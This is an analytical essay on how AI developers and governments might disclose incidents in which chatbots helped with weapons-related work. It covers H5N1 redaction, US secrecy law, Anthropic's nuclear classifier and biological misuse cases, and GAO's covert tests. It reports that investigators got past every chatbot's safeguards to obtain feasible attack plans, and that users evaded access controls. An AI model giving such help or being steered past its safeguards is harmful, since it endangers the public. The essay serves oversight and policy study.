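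The argument is sound for many individual facts, such as the fact that botulinum toxin is lethal. But facts scattered across the literature are much less useful than the same facts in the right order. Someone has to find them, discard the errors and work out which ones fit together. They must also supply what the papers leave out, since scientists write for colleagues who already have laboratory experience. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, language models can help with all of this, including by substituting for knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire. Anthropic has likewise said that advanced models could help people judge which information is reliable.

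In one of Anthropic's cases, which involved a conventional weapon, for example, a user in China wanted to identify a component of a high-power microwave weapon and the company that supplied it. Somebody had deliberately obscured the supply chain, and no single source contained the answer. The user drew on more than a dozen open and commercial databases, ranked the public sources by credibility and, with Claude's help, assigned probabilities to the possible answers.

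Investigators could accidentally do some of this work for an attacker when they write an incident report. Explaining how a user's questions fitted together puts the facts in order, and also saying which answers were correct removes the errors. The value of n can therefore be well above zero even for a report that contains only public facts.

The same reasoning makes redaction less reliable, because a model may be able to fill in a step that was deleted from a report. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI systems may become able to use public literature to recreate abilities that developers had withheld from biological tools. Redaction therefore works best for facts that appear nowhere in the literature. In an incident report, many of those facts are about the company, such as what its monitors are set to detect and where its filters are weak.

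### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011 two research groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as a model for human flu. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between humans. Scientists had been unsure whether it could evolve to spread between mammals. The groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

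Fouchier had meanwhile announced his result at a conference. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that the press seized on his description of the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". By the time anyone considered secrecy, the idea was already public and widely noticed, and only the data could still be protected.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review both papers. The board voted unanimously against publishing either in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It advised the journals to print the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The US National Institutes of Health's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011)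 called the advice non-binding and said the government was working on a secure way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need for them.

The plan depended on that secure channel, because the journals would consider redacted papers only if flu researchers and surveillance laboratories could obtain the removed details. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that nobody could set up such a channel quickly. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reports that American and Dutch export rules were among the obstacles. The meeting led to a letter in which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication.

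The board met again at the end of March, when it read revised manuscripts, questioned the authors and received a classified security briefing. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could help laboratories recognise dangerous strains in nature. The majority also feared that withholding useful health information would damage international cooperation against pandemics.

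Board member Ken Berns gave a more practical explanation in *One Study, Two Paths*. He said officials had found that "they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international system for passing on the details and no agency was willing to run one.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's revised paper would still enable misuse immediately. They also doubted it would bring much benefit soon, since existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. They thought watching for the laboratory mutations might distract people from more important natural ones. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to get the earlier advice reversed.

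The US health secretary accepted the new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* later published Fouchier's in a special issue that anyone could read. But the board had advised against adding any information that would let someone build a virus both highly lethal and airborne. CIDRAP News suggested this might refer to another result, which Osterholm said Fouchier had described to the board. Osterholm argued that the board had only postponed the problem until "the next manuscript".

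Supporters of openness can point out that the board withdrew its own warning within months. The blog emptywheel went too far in calling the fears "entirely unfounded", because a third of the voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's data after hearing the new evidence, and even a long period without an attack would not prove that the risk had been small. A stronger, practical argument for openness is that without a way to share the missing details, redaction would have kept them from the flu laboratories too.

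Those who favour caution can reply that the board never rejected redaction in principle. Its members had clearer information about the virus in March than in the previous autumn, and both the majority and the dissenters still wanted the government to create a secure channel. In November 2012 the board published criteria for future cases in NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). Four features might justify removing details, delaying publication or limiting who receives a paper:

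- The research creates a risk of substantial harm.
- The harm could come soon.
- Countermeasures are missing or inadequate.
- People could misuse the work with little further information and with skills and materials that are easy to obtain.

In the formula above, a lack of countermeasures means a long delay, d, and ease of misuse means a high g. The board suggested that holding back a finding until countermeasures were widely available might sometimes be right. It also acknowledged that its split vote showed how much such decisions depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

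An AI incident report should usually be easier to redact than a flu paper, because a regulator can often act on an incident without the details needed to reproduce it. Other scientists cannot check a flu experiment without its methods, and the surveillance laboratories wanted the exact mutations. The main exception is a failed safeguard, because a rival developer may need to know exactly how it failed to be able to test its own safeguards. Sharing those details safely requires the kind of secure channel that the flu researchers lacked.

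## What secrecy law covers, and what it leaves open

No American secrecy law stopped the journals from printing the flu papers, so the government could only ask them to leave out the methods. If the papers had described how to build a hydrogen bomb, the government could have gone to court to stop publication. US law treats nuclear weapons information as secret no matter who produces it, but has no equivalent for biology or chemistry. A developer that finds a dangerous conversation in its logs therefore has very different obligations depending on the type of weapon discussed.

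### Nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as "all data" about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. According to *Security Classification of Information*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, Congress passed an earlier version of the act in 1946 to continue the strict controls of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

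The definition applies no matter who produced the data, so lawyers call such information "born secret". Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public sources. According to the paper, the government classified the design.

Zhang and Henderson argue that a chatbot might also communicate Restricted Data if it explained how to build a nuclear bomb, even if it had worked out the explanation from public sources. They suggest that the weights of an openly released model might be secret if users could extract such information from them. If the developer instead keeps the weights private and filters the answers, perhaps only the answers would be secret.

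The Department of Energy's rules make this less automatic. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the department can classify information that a private person produced without a government contract only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy decides so in writing. The department must announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but need not reveal any details. Zhang and Henderson do not discuss this requirement, which weakens their argument. Until such a decision is made, a developer can reasonably argue that its model's answer is not classified. However, the developer cannot be sure, because the same rules presume that new information fitting the definition is classified until the department's Director of Classification decides otherwise.

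Much nuclear information is not secret. Under the rules, detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed to be Restricted Data, but basic physics, the general effects of nuclear weapons and most information about civilian reactors are presumed to be unclassified. The Director must consider whether a fact is so widely known that classifying it would discredit the classification system, and cannot classify new information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. Most information about radiological weapons probably falls outside the definition of Restricted Data too, because these weapons need neither a nuclear explosion nor special nuclear material.

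### Biological and chemical information

For other subjects, the main rules come from Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, confirmed in August 2026 that this order still defines them, in ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). An official can classify information only if all four of these conditions hold:

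- The official has the authority to classify it.
- The government owns, produced or controls the information, or somebody produced it for the government.
- It concerns a listed subject, one of which is the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction.
- Its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security in a way the official can describe.

The second condition excludes most of the information an AI company holds. When Claude drafted a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox, the conversation belonged to Anthropic and its customer. No official could have classified it under the order, however dangerous its contents. The order also forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

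The government can still classify its own work on an incident, such as a federal agency's analysis of a company's report. It can also classify a collection of unclassified reports if together they reveal something that none reveals alone, such as a pattern of attempts across several companies. Neither step would stop a company from publishing its own account.

A company working for the government has less freedom to publish. Under the order, contractors who produce information they believe needs classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A developer that tests its model under a federal contract might have to keep the results secret, although it could publish the same results if it had paid for the test itself.

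Criminal law also limits what people can do with unclassified weapons information. Since 1999, it has been a federal crime to distribute instructions for making a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that they be used in a violent crime, or to give them to someone while knowing that the person intends to use them that way. A company that publishes a careless incident report has neither that intent nor that knowledge, so this law probably would not apply to it.

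### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said that all the information came from unclassified sources. Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'* that the government's legal theory did not require it to prove that anyone had classified the information or leaked it.

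Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. To his knowledge, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before. In his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), he accepted that some of the material was public but found that the article also contained concepts that were not. He gave weight to the skill needed to select and combine the relevant facts. He thought the article would not let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but that it might save a medium-sized country from wasting time on approaches that do not work.

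Warren's central argument was the "disparity of risk" between two possible mistakes. If the court wrongly silenced the magazine, it would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but people could correct that mistake later. Wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Warren also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

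The first argument is too broad, because a judge who compares the worst outcomes without asking how likely they are could suppress almost anything remotely connected to a catastrophe. The second does not account for what the magazine was trying to show. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, believed that secrecy was ineffective, and an outsider's ability to assemble the details was evidence for that view. A newspaper investigating a chatbot's safeguards has the same difficulty, because the dangerous answer itself is often the most convincing proof that they failed.

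The injunction failed within six months. Physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn identifying published sources for the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to another senator. The Madison *Press Connection* published it in September, and the Justice Department dropped its case the next day, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records the appeal's dismissal on 1 October, and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

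The case settled little because no higher court decided whether the injunction was lawful. Warren's opinion was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, which may influence other courts but does not bind them. The Atomic Energy Act punishes people who disclose Restricted Data with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to harm the United States or help a foreign country. Zhang and Henderson note that Warren seemed to infer this belief from the danger of the information itself. A court that drew the same inference about an AI company could also cite the company's public warnings that its models might help people build weapons.

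The Federation of American Scientists anticipated the present dispute in its brief in the case. It suggested that a technology such as recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising policy questions that the public urgently needed to discuss. It recommended settling such conflicts outside court.

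### Forbidding and compelling disclosure

The First Amendment protects companies as well as newspapers, and courts presume that any order stopping publication in advance is unconstitutional. When Judge Warren blocked an article about the hydrogen bomb, he relied partly on a specific statute. That was one reason he distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to publish in 1971. A government trying to suppress a company's report on a biological incident would have no comparable statute. Mark and Scher (2025) similarly argue that classifying AI research would be "a classic prior restraint". But the First Amendment does not force an agency to publish its own copy of a report, and a company can agree by contract to keep quiet.

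Compelling a company to speak raises a separate constitutional problem. The Supreme Court has given governments considerable freedom to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information from businesses about their products, but they have less freedom to require opinions. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California found parts of two state laws probably unconstitutional. One required social media companies to report how they defined and treated hate speech and misinformation. The other required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and give those assessments to the state on request. The court ruled against the second requirement even though the state had promised to keep the assessments confidential.

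A requirement to report facts, such as when the event occurred, what the model did and whether a filter blocked the answer, should be easier to defend than a requirement to judge how dangerous the model is. The state laws come closest to requiring that judgment when they make a company explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, because the company may have to say whether its model gave "expert-level assistance".

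### Export controls and sensitive unclassified information

Export controls cover some biological and chemical information that classification does not. The Commerce Department's rules restrict technology for producing certain pathogens, toxins and chemicals, and they treat sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A developer that sent a detailed technical report to its London office, or showed it to a foreign employee in San Francisco, might need a licence.

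The same rules generally exempt unclassified information that has been published, including on a company's public website. A company might therefore need a licence to send a dangerous method to one trusted foreign expert but not to publish it. The exemption protects ordinary science, but it does not cover private warnings to a few foreign defenders, which O'Brien and colleagues recommend. The State Department's separate rules for military technology are stricter, and the department has maintained that people need permission before making controlled technical data public for the first time.

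The US government also protects some unclassified information, for instance because it affects privacy or security. The White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010) created a common system for information that agencies must safeguard in this way. The system applies to agencies and to people who hold information on their behalf, so it does not cover an AI company's ordinary logs. A narrower category covers unclassified nuclear information that could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. According to PolicyRisk, a website that explains regulations, people can see this information without a formal security clearance.

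These categories let an agency give selected recipients details that it would not publish. They may be more useful than classification for biology and chemistry, because the hospital staff and DNA suppliers who need a warning rarely have security clearances.

### Britain and the European Union

British secrecy law depends mainly on who discloses information and why. The Official Secrets Act 1989 chiefly binds officials, government contractors and people who receive secrets from them. The National Security Act 2023 covers anyone who discloses protected information for a purpose harmful to the United Kingdom, but only when there is a link to a foreign power. An honest incident report would fall under neither Act unless its contents came from the government. Nuclear information again has special rules. A 2001 Act makes it a crime to recklessly disclose information that might endanger the security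 of nuclear material or a nuclear site, and regulations restrict information about uranium enrichment.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on what the system is for, not on the subject of the incident. If a member of the public got help with a nerve agent from an ordinary chatbot and somebody died, the developer would still have to report it. A version built solely for a defence ministry would fall outside the Act. EU treaties also allow a member state to withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests, but a company cannot use that right to avoid reporting to the AI Office.

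In 2012 the Dutch government used European export controls to require Ron Fouchier to obtain a licence before sending the final version of his H5N1 paper to *Science*. EU rules exempted basic research and information already in the public domain, but Dutch officials thought neither exemption applied. Fouchier obtained the licence under protest and challenged the requirement in court. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, and an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding the main question. European companies therefore cannot assume that publishing a dangerous method is exempt because anyone will be able to read it.

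### Reporting a possible secret without a clearance

Suppose a reviewer at an American AI company finds that a model has given a user what looks like a detailed description of part of a nuclear weapon, and the company must report the incident to a state agency. Present laws would probably require this report only after a mass-casualty attack, but a lower threshold would make reporting more likely. Neither the reviewer nor the state official who receives the report has a security clearance.

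The reviewer cannot tell whether the answer is Restricted Data, because the government keeps its classification guides from people who do not need them. Finding the same facts online would not show that they are unclassified, because an unauthorised release does not automatically declassify information. A friend with a clearance could not help either. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm whether suspected secrets in public sources are accurate or classified, since even a comment could help an adversary.

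A reviewer who sends the full answer to a state agency in an honest report would probably not be committing a serious crime, because the main offence depends on what the sender intends or has reason to believe. That offence, set out in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, covers anyone who has such data, "lawfully or unlawfully". It carries up to ten years in prison for people with reason to believe the data will be used to harm the United States or help a foreign country, and up to life for people who intend either result.

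The U.S. Code also sets a fine of up to $12,500 for knowingly giving Restricted Data to someone not authorised to receive it, even without a harmful purpose. The offence applies to current and former federal employees, contractors and licensees, as well as contractors' staff. Frontier developers often have federal contracts, so their reviewers may be covered. The sender must know or have reason to believe that the data is restricted, so a careful reviewer is in a worse legal position than one who never considers whether it is.

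The state official may not be entitled to read the answer either, because access to Restricted Data normally requires a clearance from the Department of Energy. Obama's order lets the head of a federal agency share classified information with people who lack clearance when there is an imminent threat to life. But it doesn't give companies this power, and it leaves the handling of Restricted Data to the Atomic Energy Act.

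The company can avoid most of these problems by splitting the report. It could tell the state when the incident occurred, that the model gave a detailed answer about nuclear weapons design and that the filter failed to block it. The state laws require only a short, plain statement, so this would probably be enough. The company could then ask the Department of Energy how to hand over the conversation securely.

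The state would still struggle to check the company's account. State law excludes risks from information already public in a similar form, so someone has to compare the model's answer with the public literature. The experts best able to make that comparison have clearances and may not be free to share their conclusion. If the department told the state that the answer was Restricted Data, it would also suggest that the answer was correct. Even a Federal Register notice without details would reveal that someone outside the government had recently produced something worth classifying.

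Zhang and Henderson also raise the possibility that federal law displaces state rules on nuclear information altogether. This objection seems weaker against a reporting duty than against a law that tries to control the information itself. The Supreme Court has not read the Atomic Energy Act as excluding states from all nuclear matters. In 1984 it allowed a jury to award punitive damages under state law against a company that had contaminated a worker with plutonium. A state law that requires a report that an incident occurred, but not the technical details, is unlikely to conflict with the federal rules.

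### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic faced a similar problem when it wanted to detect nuclear weapons queries without learning nuclear secrets. From April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, tested whether Claude would reveal dangerous information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the tests took place in a top secret computing environment. An ordinary chatbot would have been unsuitable because officials are not allowed to enter classified information into AI systems connected to the internet, a rule that ISOO (2026) restated in March.

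The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it announced in August 2025. The company could not show the government its users' private conversations, so it tested the classifier on artificial ones. The NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels, and Anthropic used the agency's comments to improve the system.

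In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed weapons query, nearly three-quarters of the test prompts must have been harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. If the total was close to 300, only about 80 prompts were harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4% could plausibly label all of them correctly.

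Even a low false-alarm rate matters because real weapons queries are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a genuine weapons query, and the classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag 95 real queries and about 10,000 harmless ones. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real traffic, the false alarms included conversations about nuclear news from the Middle East. A second system that reviewed groups of flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

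Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the project "security theater", arguing that the classifier is unnecessary if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a fair objection to any suggestion that Claude was about to leak classified documents, but it is less persuasive about the risk that a model could combine public facts into something new, as Morland and Phillips did. A better reason for caution is that the NNSA could share only signs that were safe to release. If the most revealing questions are classified, the classifier may miss them, and outsiders cannot tell how much it misses.

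The classifier was still experimental when Anthropic announced it. On a later page about its work with the Department of Energy, Anthropic lists the classifier among its past projects and says it hopes to expand the partnership. The page describes the joint development as finished, but does not establish whether the classifier still runs or whether the NNSA updates its list of signs.

Companies could use the same method for incident reports. If the NNSA numbered its warning signs, a company could report that a conversation matched signs four and nine, and that the model had answered. The agency would know what kind of help the user had sought, but someone who stole the report without the list would learn almost nothing. A biological version would be harder to set up because no single agency controls the relevant knowledge, but fewer classification rules would restrict it.

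## What the public gains from being told

Outside the nuclear field, US secrecy law mostly leaves a company free to publish what it finds in its own records. The case for doing so rests on four claims: outsiders find errors that insiders miss, other developers and laboratories can act on warnings, voters and legislators need evidence, and companies behave better when their failures become known.

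Three disclosures in 2026 provide some evidence about these claims. In April, the New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) drew on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with the newspaper. In September, Anthropic described five biological cases from its own platform. In November, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, released the results of its covert tests on four chatbots in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

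### Finding errors

People who build a safeguard tend to share assumptions about how it might fail, and an outsider may not share them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make, but still thought the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence. The review did not concern weapons, but it shows that an outsider can find a gap in a company's reasoning that has nothing to do with dangerous technical details.

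Experts hired by a company and shown everything in confidence cannot make it act on what they find, though they would probably find more than the public could, and attackers would learn nothing. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested a chatbot for its maker before launch, and it explained how to make a notorious pathogen harder to treat and how to release it. The company then added some safeguards, but Relman told The New York Times he considered them insufficient. A confidentiality agreement stopped him from naming the chatbot, so outsiders don't know which company to ask whether it has done more since.

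### Warning other developers and laboratories

A published warning can reach people its author has never heard of. In 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could produce thousands of variants of dangerous genetic sequences that DNA sellers' screening software would miss. They also suggested a way to improve the software. Any seller could read the paper and check its own system, including small firms that no one would have thought to warn directly.

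Private warnings can include details too sensitive to publish. In its September report, Anthropic listed web domains, a network address and app names for a network of deceptive dating apps, so other companies could search their own records for them. It gave no such list for the biological cases. In the chikungunya case, it shared its findings privately with the affected AI developers and government authorities. A small developer outside that group could learn from the published report that resellers were supplying virologists with covert access to American models, but not how to recognise one of those resellers.

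Even so, the small developer now has a reason to look and knows whom to ask. A general warning like this is easy to justify under the publication test described earlier because it gives attackers almost no new information. For biological incidents, though, most of the practical benefit to other companies comes from the private message.

### Informing voters and legislators

Legislators who want to set a reporting threshold need to know how much help chatbots give. The evidence is mixed, so a legislator who has heard of only one finding could easily write a bad law. The New York Times described one study in which ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work. Other research, including a study that AI companies backed, found that chatbots could teach beginners some laboratory skills but helped little with the full range of tasks involved in making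 a virus from scratch.

Published assessments also let outsiders see how quickly the risk is changing. *Bioweapon.AI*, an online history of biological weapons, compares several of them. In December 2024 a group of researchers from universities and AI companies concluded that current language models posed no immediate risk. By April 2025 OpenAI thought its models were approaching its "high risk" level. The following month Anthropic published trials in which Claude Opus 4 made people about two and a half times better at relevant tasks.

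A government may keep its findings private for reasons that have little to do with danger. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a US government exercise whose report was never published. One anonymous participant suspected that officials had suppressed it because of political resistance to diversity topics. Another theory was that the government had shifted its attention to AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. In July 2025 the administration's AI action plan called for the same kind of testing.

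Legislators could instead hear the evidence in closed briefings, which would spare voters frightening stories that they are poorly placed to judge. News coverage of Anthropic's report shows why this idea is attractive. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists in its biological cases intended harm, and Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* made that clear. But the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said the scientists had used the models "to develop biological weapons".

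But closed briefings would make exaggeration harder to correct without preventing it. Anyone can compare the *Examiner*'s sentence with Anthropic's text and see that it exaggerates. A legislator who hears the same exaggeration in a closed briefing may have no independent virologist to ask.

### Changing how companies behave

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and other scientists gave transcripts to The New York Times. They worried that news articles might guide attackers, but hoped that public scrutiny would push companies to make their products safer. There are some signs that it does. A Google tool had given one scientist 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus that once caused a pandemic. Google told the newspaper that its newest models would no longer answer that request. However, companies update their models constantly, and Google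 might have made this change anyway.

Warning officials in private does not reliably work either. In 2023 Esvelt asked ChatGPT how to assemble a pathogen capable of mass death, and a colleague took the unassembled ingredients to a meeting at the White House. Nearly three years later, reporters could still get ChatGPT to discuss details of the same virus.

Publicity can also lead to narrow fixes. Esvelt said that Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters to refuse questions about one threat to agriculture. The newspaper found that the change did not cover every version of Claude still available. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said this was intentional because older models were less likely to give harmful information.

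A more serious objection is that publicity punishes companies that look for problems. When Anthropic disclosed its chemical weapons test results in February 2026, Axios ran the headline *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), which a company that had never run the test would have avoided.

If every developer had to publish the same kinds of results, being candid would put a company at less of a disadvantage. Companies would still be tempted to run easier tests, but they already are, and at present they can also withhold what they find.

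### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from online scams to missile software. As far as Anthropic knew, the biological chapter was the first of its kind from a private company.

The public already had some evidence from other sources. In 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor and accused him of trying to extract the poison ricin for the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already online. Anthropic's claim to be first therefore applies to companies' disclosures about their own users.

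No state law required Anthropic to report any of its five cases:

- The grant application that Anthropic blocked in May was for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. It came through a service with dozens of life scientists as customers, some of them associated with military institutions.
- A researcher spent several weeks, and thousands of messages, planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The plan was at an early stage, but Anthropic thought the research group probably had samples of the virus.
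- The grant application on orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family, came from a reseller's customer. Its stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen its defences.
- A researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules from them. The project aimed to find painkillers and other medicines, but it could also have produced paralysing agents.
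- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic's safeguards restricted the chikungunya and bird flu work but let the orthopoxvirus application through. They also allowed most of the venom and toxin work, because Anthropic had designed its classifier to stop beginners from getting help with known weapons. The company concluded that a filter alone cannot separate medicine from weapons research at this level. It wants to offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

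Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases. In the chikungunya case, it also worked with partners to take down the networks that had carried the traffic. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the service again under new identities, with Claude writing much of the code. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of its results.

Anthropic's 30-day search linked about 35 research efforts to adversarial state institutions. In the dual-use projects among them, Claude's contribution ranged from organising documents to speeding up the research itself. Anthropic thought the cases showed that state-linked scientists routinely evade its access controls, often knowing that their work could have military uses. It did not take any of the cases as evidence that an attack with Claude's help was imminent. It hoped that publishing the cases would start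 a conversation with other companies and with governments.

### What a reader can verify

Anthropic did not name the institutions or countries, to protect the scientists from harm. It said it was also withholding the specific agents and techniques, but it named chikungunya and described the bird flu virus as an H5 virus. It described the toxins only in broad terms. It may have meant particular strains and molecules when it said "specific agents", but a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic made a deliberate exception or failed to follow its own rule.

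Anthropic is also inconsistent about naming countries. In the chapter on conventional weapons, it says that three cases came from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen, and in another chapter it accuses named Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities. It may have had good reason to be more cautious about biology, where naming both a country and a virus might narrow the search to a handful of laboratories. But it wrote that international compliance assessments had raised concerns about the venom researcher's location, including the possible use of AI for biological weapons. Some assessments of this kind are public and name countries, as extracts in *Bioweapon.AI* show, so a determined reader could narrow down the possible countries.

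Outsiders can check very little of the rest. They can confirm that the viruses exist and that research on them has both medical and military uses, but not what the scientists asked, whether the chikungunya work belonged to a military institute, or whether Claude's help with bird flu was as limited as Anthropic estimated. The figure of 35 research efforts depends on which institutions Anthropic judged to be adversarial, and the company did not list them.

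A careful reader can still check the report for inconsistencies. Anthropic said in the introduction that it had disrupted the activity in each case, but its account of the chikungunya operator suggests that "interrupted" would have been more accurate, at least in that case. This is a modest example of an outsider finding an error, and it was possible only because Anthropic included an embarrassing fact it could have left out.

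Two outside experts read the report before its release. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

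Both went further than Anthropic, which had said only that the work could support weapons development. Weber may be right, but the published facts do not establish that any of the five scientists was a weapons developer. Volz says both experts reviewed the report but does not mention them having access to the conversations behind it. Their support is good evidence that the subject matters, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic described the cases accurately.

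### The covert tests of four chatbots

The GAO tests concerned explosives and the electrical grid, not CBRN weapons, but the auditors faced a similar decision about what to publish. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked them to find out how people could misuse commercial AI. They chose the four most widely used platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and randomly assigned each a scenario and a letter from A to D. Platforms A and B received the bombing scenario, and C and D received the grid attack scenario.

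All four chatbots produced plans that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. The platforms' safeguards reacted every time, for instance by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators always got past them. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and found some mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place. According to the summary page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information was not new, but the chatbots had assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months.

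GAO named the four platforms in the published version but did not disclose which letter refers to which platform. It also removed specific results to prevent misuse and redacted an attack timeline that one platform generated. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO shared its findings with the companies on request.

The redactions removed working attack plans from a public document, which is easy to defend. Identifying the chatbots by letter hid which one had given the most useful help, but this probably protected the public only slightly. Anyone reading the report learns that all four gave usable answers, so an attacker has little need to know which was which.

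Using letters instead of names did protect the companies from an unfair comparison. GAO ran the test once on each platform and used different scenarios. Platforms A and B suggested an exact date and time for an attack, while D suggested only a season, but the difference might be due to chance or the choice of target. If GAO had published the names, newspapers would probably have ranked the companies anyway.

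The published results do not show which of the four names belongs to which letter, which makes it harder to hold a particular company to account. A customer cannot tell which chatbot helped plan which attack. A legislator cannot compare a company's result with its earlier promises, and a later test could not establish whether the maker of Platform B had improved. Even the companies had difficulty, and Anthropic told GAO that it took the finding seriously but could not verify it, according to Mascaro (2026) in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.

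Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said they had since strengthened their safeguards. If so, the key matching letters to names is becoming less useful to attackers but is still just as useful for assessing what the companies knew and promised at the time. Running each scenario several times on every platform would have made the comparison fairer and removed the best reason for hiding the names.

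Despite these limits, the report was useful to legislators. Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, said that one of her first hearings would examine AI risks and ways to improve safety. She could still have held a hearing after a secret briefing, but without being able to explain to voters why it was necessary.

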